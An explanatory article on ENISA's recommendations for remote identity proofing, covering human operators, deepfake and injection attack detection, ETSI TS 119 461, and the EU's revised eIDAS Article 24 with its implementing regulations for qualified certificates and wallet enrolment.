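To reach a high level of assurance without a chip, ENISA recommended recording video of both sides of the document while the applicant tilts it, and having specialised software and an expert operator examine the video. The Chaos Computer Club's 2022 test of German video identification shows that video checks can fail. Stakeholders told ENISA that methods for detecting fake documents were less mature than those for detecting fake faces. This is partly because most European countries prohibit making forged documents, even for testing, and the few exceptions require police approval and supervision.

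### The case for human operators

The service providers ENISA interviewed for its 2022 report thought people were still necessary, even though most considered software better at comparing faces. An operator can notice that an applicant is unconscious or that someone is pointing a gun at them. Operators may also recognise a kind of attack the software has never encountered, and people have to label examples of new fraud before developers can train software to detect it.

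ENISA recommended letting operators stop a session without explaining why. It also recommended assigning operators unpredictably, which makes it harder for an applicant to arrange to meet one who has taken a bribe.

Operators, however, have a poor record of detecting fake faces. If each of the 11 images in ENISA's mask test was a yes-or-no question, someone guessing at random would get five or six wrong. Participants averaged three mistakes, which is better than chance but not good enough for a security check. They were also looking for masks, whereas an operator sees mostly genuine applicants. In the earlier example, 50 of the 97,070 people who pass liveness detection are attackers. An operator reviewing every accepted session would see a fake about once in 1,900 sessions, and it is difficult to stay alert for something that rare.

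Sending operators only the cases where the software has low confidence helps with blurred pictures and borderline matches, but operators never see a deepfake that the software accepts with high confidence.

By 2024 ENISA doubted that operators could reliably recognise synthetic faces and expected software to outperform them soon. It suggested that people concentrate on monitoring attacks and looking for new threats. Yet most of the supervisory bodies it interviewed considered fully automatic systems insufficient for high-risk uses. ENISA also expected validating defences against injection to take more than five years of research. Moving people from individual sessions to monitoring may improve deepfake detection, but it would also remove the person most likely to notice that an applicant is acting under threat.

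## ENISA's recommendations and what EU law and standards did with them

The original Article 24(1)(d) of eIDAS allowed a remote identity check for a qualified certificate only if it was as reliable as meeting the applicant in person. To apply that test, an auditor had to know how reliable an in-person meeting is, and ENISA argued in 2021 that nobody really knew.

### Physical presence as a benchmark

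ENISA observed that people assume in-person checks are secure because they are familiar. Organisations do not test these checks against specific cases or measure how many impostors get through. Many also have no set procedure for examining documents, and the clerk may have no training in it. ENISA concluded that physical presence alone does not make a check secure. Security depends on how an organisation carries out the check, so a careful remote check can be safer than a careless in-person one.

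This is a good argument against using physical presence as a benchmark, but it does not show that remote checks are good enough. ENISA had no error rates for clerks, so it could not say that they did worse than software. It also conceded that a document's security features may be harder to verify in a video or picture. A clerk can feel the surface of a passport and hold it under an ultraviolet lamp, and an attacker cannot inject false video into a face-to-face check.

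Authorities that insisted on physical presence therefore had some reason for caution. Even some countries that had allowed remote proofing as an emergency measure during the COVID-19 lockdowns worried that it was not very secure and wanted European standards for assessing it.

ENISA suggested comparing remote and face-to-face identity proofing by analysing the risks of both with the same measures. Its report did not make this comparison, as both of its worked examples were remote processes. In 2022 ENISA again described the goal as a level of confidence equivalent to that of a face-to-face check.

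### Different rules in different countries

Point (d) also required a method to be "recognised at national level", and countries disagreed about what that meant. Some supervisory bodies wanted a specific law permitting remote proofing. Others considered it permitted unless a law prohibited it, and asked only for an auditor's assessment.

ENISA found similar disagreements about the rest of Article 24(1). Some countries treated a remote session as "physical presence" under point (a). Under point (b), some accepted only electronic identities that a member state had notified to the Commission, while others also accepted bank identities. In ENISA's questionnaire, 80% of the conformity assessment bodies that responded called the lack of harmonisation a problem.

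ENISA illustrated the consequences with the example of a bank in a country that does not allow remote proofing for qualified certificates. Anti-money-laundering law lets the bank identify new customers online by their qualified signatures. Providers in the bank's own country cannot issue the necessary certificates without meeting the customers, so they lose the business to a provider in a country with looser rules. Even if the national authority considers remote proofing unsafe, it cannot protect its citizens from it, because it has to recognise the foreign certificates.

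The EU had required countries to accept each other's certificates but had not agreed on a common way to check the identity of the people who receive them. ENISA warned that this favoured the least demanding national rules and would probably become unsustainable.

### What ENISA recommended

ENISA asked EU lawmakers to clarify all four points of Article 24(1) and to set common standards for auditing remote proofing. Under its proposal, once one country had accredited a method, the others would accept it too. ENISA wanted proofing methods graded by the eIDAS levels of low, substantial and high, with error rates that allow comparisons between them. It also asked for uniform rules on reading document chips and on using fake documents in tests.

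ENISA recommended that governments let providers check online whether a document is lost or stolen, and give providers the technical support they need to read the chips in documents. In 2022 it added its advice on taking passport photos on site and called for more laboratory evaluations.

ENISA advised providers to analyse their risks systematically and to combine methods with different weaknesses. For example, software can extract and screen the data before fraud experts review the recording. It also advised them to test their systems regularly, and in 2022 it suggested paying bounties to people who fool the liveness check or bypass the camera. A simple procedure also helps, because customers who know what to expect are more likely to notice a phishing site that imitates it.

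Providers cannot stop every impostor, so the practical aim is to make fraud cost more than it yields. Suppose an attack costs €3,000 to prepare and each false account yields €500. An attacker who succeeds only once loses €2,500, but one who succeeds 100 times makes €47,000. Providers can make an attack unprofitable by recognising it quickly, even if it succeeds the first few times. Warnings from other providers would help them recognise it sooner.

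ENISA also accepted that a cheaper, less certain check may be enough for services where a false identity would cause little financial damage.

### ETSI's standard and France's earlier rules

The standards body ETSI was working on the same problem at the same time as ENISA. It had a draft of its technical specification, TS 119 461, in December 2020, three months before ENISA's first report (ETSI, 2020). It published the first version in July 2021, four months after the report (ETSI, 2021). ENISA's report already refers to ETSI's forthcoming specification, so the order of publication is weak evidence of which body influenced the other.

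The second version, from February 2025, provides better evidence. ETSI (2025) states that its annex of threats is based on ENISA's 2021 report. The annex also shows which threats ETSI's countermeasures cover, so that organisations can compare the standard with their own risk assessments.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had issued requirements for remote identity verification providers (PVID, in the French abbreviation) even earlier, on 19 November 2020. ENISA's 2021 report lists them in its bibliography, so they were a source for it rather than a result of its advice. ENISA attributed the large number of national initiatives to the lack of common rules and standards.

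The first version of ETSI's specification had a single level of identity proofing, called Baseline. Armata (2022), in a presentation of the specification, described Baseline as reaching a "high level of confidence". The 2025 version added a level called Extended. ETSI now describes Extended as reaching a high level of confidence and Baseline as reaching only a substantial one. The levels also differ in attack potential, a measure of the effort an attack needs. A provider's risk assessment has to consider attackers with at least moderate attack potential for Baseline, and high attack potential for Extended.

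ETSI allows purely manual remote checks, such as plain video calls, only at the Baseline level, while hybrid and fully automatic checks can reach the new Extended level. Plain video calls were the most common method in ENISA's 2021 survey of trust service providers.

ETSI also requires providers to update their risk assessment every year and adapt their service to new threats. An accredited laboratory has to test their liveness detection and injection attack detection before the end of 2026, and at least every two years after that. For injection attacks, the laboratory uses the European specification CEN/TS 18099, at level 2 for Baseline and level 3 for Extended. These requirements resemble ENISA's advice, but regular risk analysis and testing are common practice in security, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that ENISA influenced ETSI.

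One ETSI requirement does address ENISA's complaint about unmeasured in-person checks. Providers must set goals for false acceptance and false rejection and test whether they meet them, for in-person as well as remote checks. However, each provider chooses its own goals. ETSI does not even cap the share of attacks that liveness detection may wrongly accept, because it expects the best achievable rate to improve quickly.

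### The new Article 24

The European Union rewrote the article in Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, adopted in April 2024. A provider of qualified certificates can now verify an applicant's identity in four ways:

- (a) The applicant uses the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for proving one's identity, or a notified electronic identity of level high.
- (b) The applicant uses a qualified certificate that a provider issued under (a), (c) or (d).
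- (c) The provider uses another method that identifies the person "with a high level of confidence". A conformity assessment body has to confirm this.
- (d) The applicant appears in person, in accordance with national law.

Checks of a passport and face by camera now fall under point (c), which mentions neither national recognition nor physical presence. In ENISA's example, the bank's country could no longer hold back its own providers by refusing to recognise the method. Auditors also no longer need to estimate how well a clerk would have done the check in person.

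The rule on existing certificates is also easier to follow. Providers previously had to find out whether an earlier certificate relied on a remote check, a distinction that ENISA said not all stakeholders understood well. Now they only have to exclude certificates whose holders identified themselves with another certificate.

These changes match much of what ENISA asked for, but the EU was already revising eIDAS when ENISA's 2021 report came out. Supervisory bodies and auditors had also complained about the lack of harmonisation. ENISA may have contributed to the new wording, but the timing does not prove it.

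The article does not define a "high level of confidence". It left the details to the European Commission, which had to name the relevant standards by 21 May 2025. The Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) two months late, on 29 July. The regulation makes the 2025 version of TS 119 461, with some changes, the reference standard from 19 August 2027.

ETSI had required laboratory tests of liveness and injection attack detection. The Commission added tests of the measures against forged physical documents and injected document videos, which filled an important gap because many attacks target documents. But the regulation lacks the uniform rules on fake test documents that ENISA had requested, so laboratories may struggle to run realistic tests in countries that prohibit forging documents.

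Another change requires providers of fully automatic proofing to set targets for their systems' false acceptance and false rejection rates, using ENISA's *Methodology for Sectoral Cybersecurity Assessments* or an equivalent method. If they also offer hybrid proofing, the targets for the automatic version must be at least as strict as those for the hybrid one. This clearly shows ENISA's influence, but the methodology is a general report on cybersecurity certification, not one of the two studies of remote proofing. ETSI (2024) had already described its own reference to the methodology as a hint towards future certification requirements.

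### Enrolling wallet users

Identity checks for wallet enrolment need to be especially careful because a provider can later accept the wallet as sufficient proof of identity for a qualified certificate. An impostor who obtained a wallet in someone else's name could then get a certificate without another check on camera.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* requires people who enrol remotely with an electronic identity at assurance level substantial to also pass a remote check at ETSI's Extended level. The check uses either an identity document or a comparison with a face image from an earlier check of comparable quality. If the document is physical, the provider has to read the face photo from its chip and authenticate the chip. This rules out a photo that a forger has pasted into a passport, but not a morphed photo that the state stored on the chip.

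The Commission excluded electronic identities whose issuers relied on automatic face comparison. Otherwise, an impostor with one good deepfake might pass both checks. If someone's enrolment fails, providers must also explain why and give them a way to resolve the problem.

The Commission acknowledged that it had not established equivalence between ETSI's levels of identity proofing and the eIDAS levels of assurance. ENISA's recommendation to grade proofing methods by the eIDAS levels therefore remains only partly fulfilled. A provider cannot assume that a check at ETSI's Extended level meets the eIDAS level "high".

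Member states were supposed to introduce the wallet by 24 December 2026, but a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission was still developing certification requirements at the time.

Banks may rely more on wallets and certificates. Liang (2026), in *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR*, reported on draft standards that would give banks and other businesses covered by anti-money-laundering law common rules for verifying customers. An earlier draft, which Springlex's unofficial website reproduces in *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis*, would require them to identify remote customers through an electronic identity with a "substantial" or "high" assurance level, or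 through a qualified trust service. They could check a passport remotely themselves only if those options were unavailable or they could not reasonably expect customers to have them. If the final version keeps this order, more banks will depend on the quality of identity checks done by others.

### Missing registers, incident data and test data

Providers still lack reliable access to registers of lost and stolen documents. ETSI noted in 2025 that some issuing authorities offer no lookup service, others restrict access, and a revoked document may take days to appear. It therefore requires providers to check whether evidence is still valid "whenever practically possible".

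For wallet enrolment, the European Commission removed that qualification, so the provider must always verify that the evidence is valid. But neither of its two regulations requires governments to open their registers, and a provider may be unable to comply if the issuing country keeps its register closed. The regulations also do not change how passport offices take photos.

ENISA's request for shared incident data has led to partial measures at most. The European Union now gives qualified providers 24 hours to report security breaches with a significant impact. It also set up a Cooperation Group in which member states and the Commission exchange information about threats and incidents, with ENISA as an observer.

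These measures can help authorities learn of serious failures, but they are less useful to a provider that wants to know which attacks others are seeing. A Finnish provider that blocks a new kind of deepfake has probably not suffered a significant breach, so it need not report the attack. A Spanish provider facing the same attack a week later may have no warning, since companies can attend the group's meetings only by invitation.

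ENISA also wanted an EU-wide dataset for comparing AI systems, with proper representation of ethnic minorities and people with disabilities, so that poorly trained systems would not be biased against them. ETSI requires providers to test liveness detection against up-to-date reference data, but it does not specify a shared dataset, and the Commission's regulations do not create one. If two providers test with different faces and different fakes, and each reports wrongly accepting 1% of attacks, a bank cannot tell from those figures which system is safer, or whether either rejects some groups of customers more often than others.
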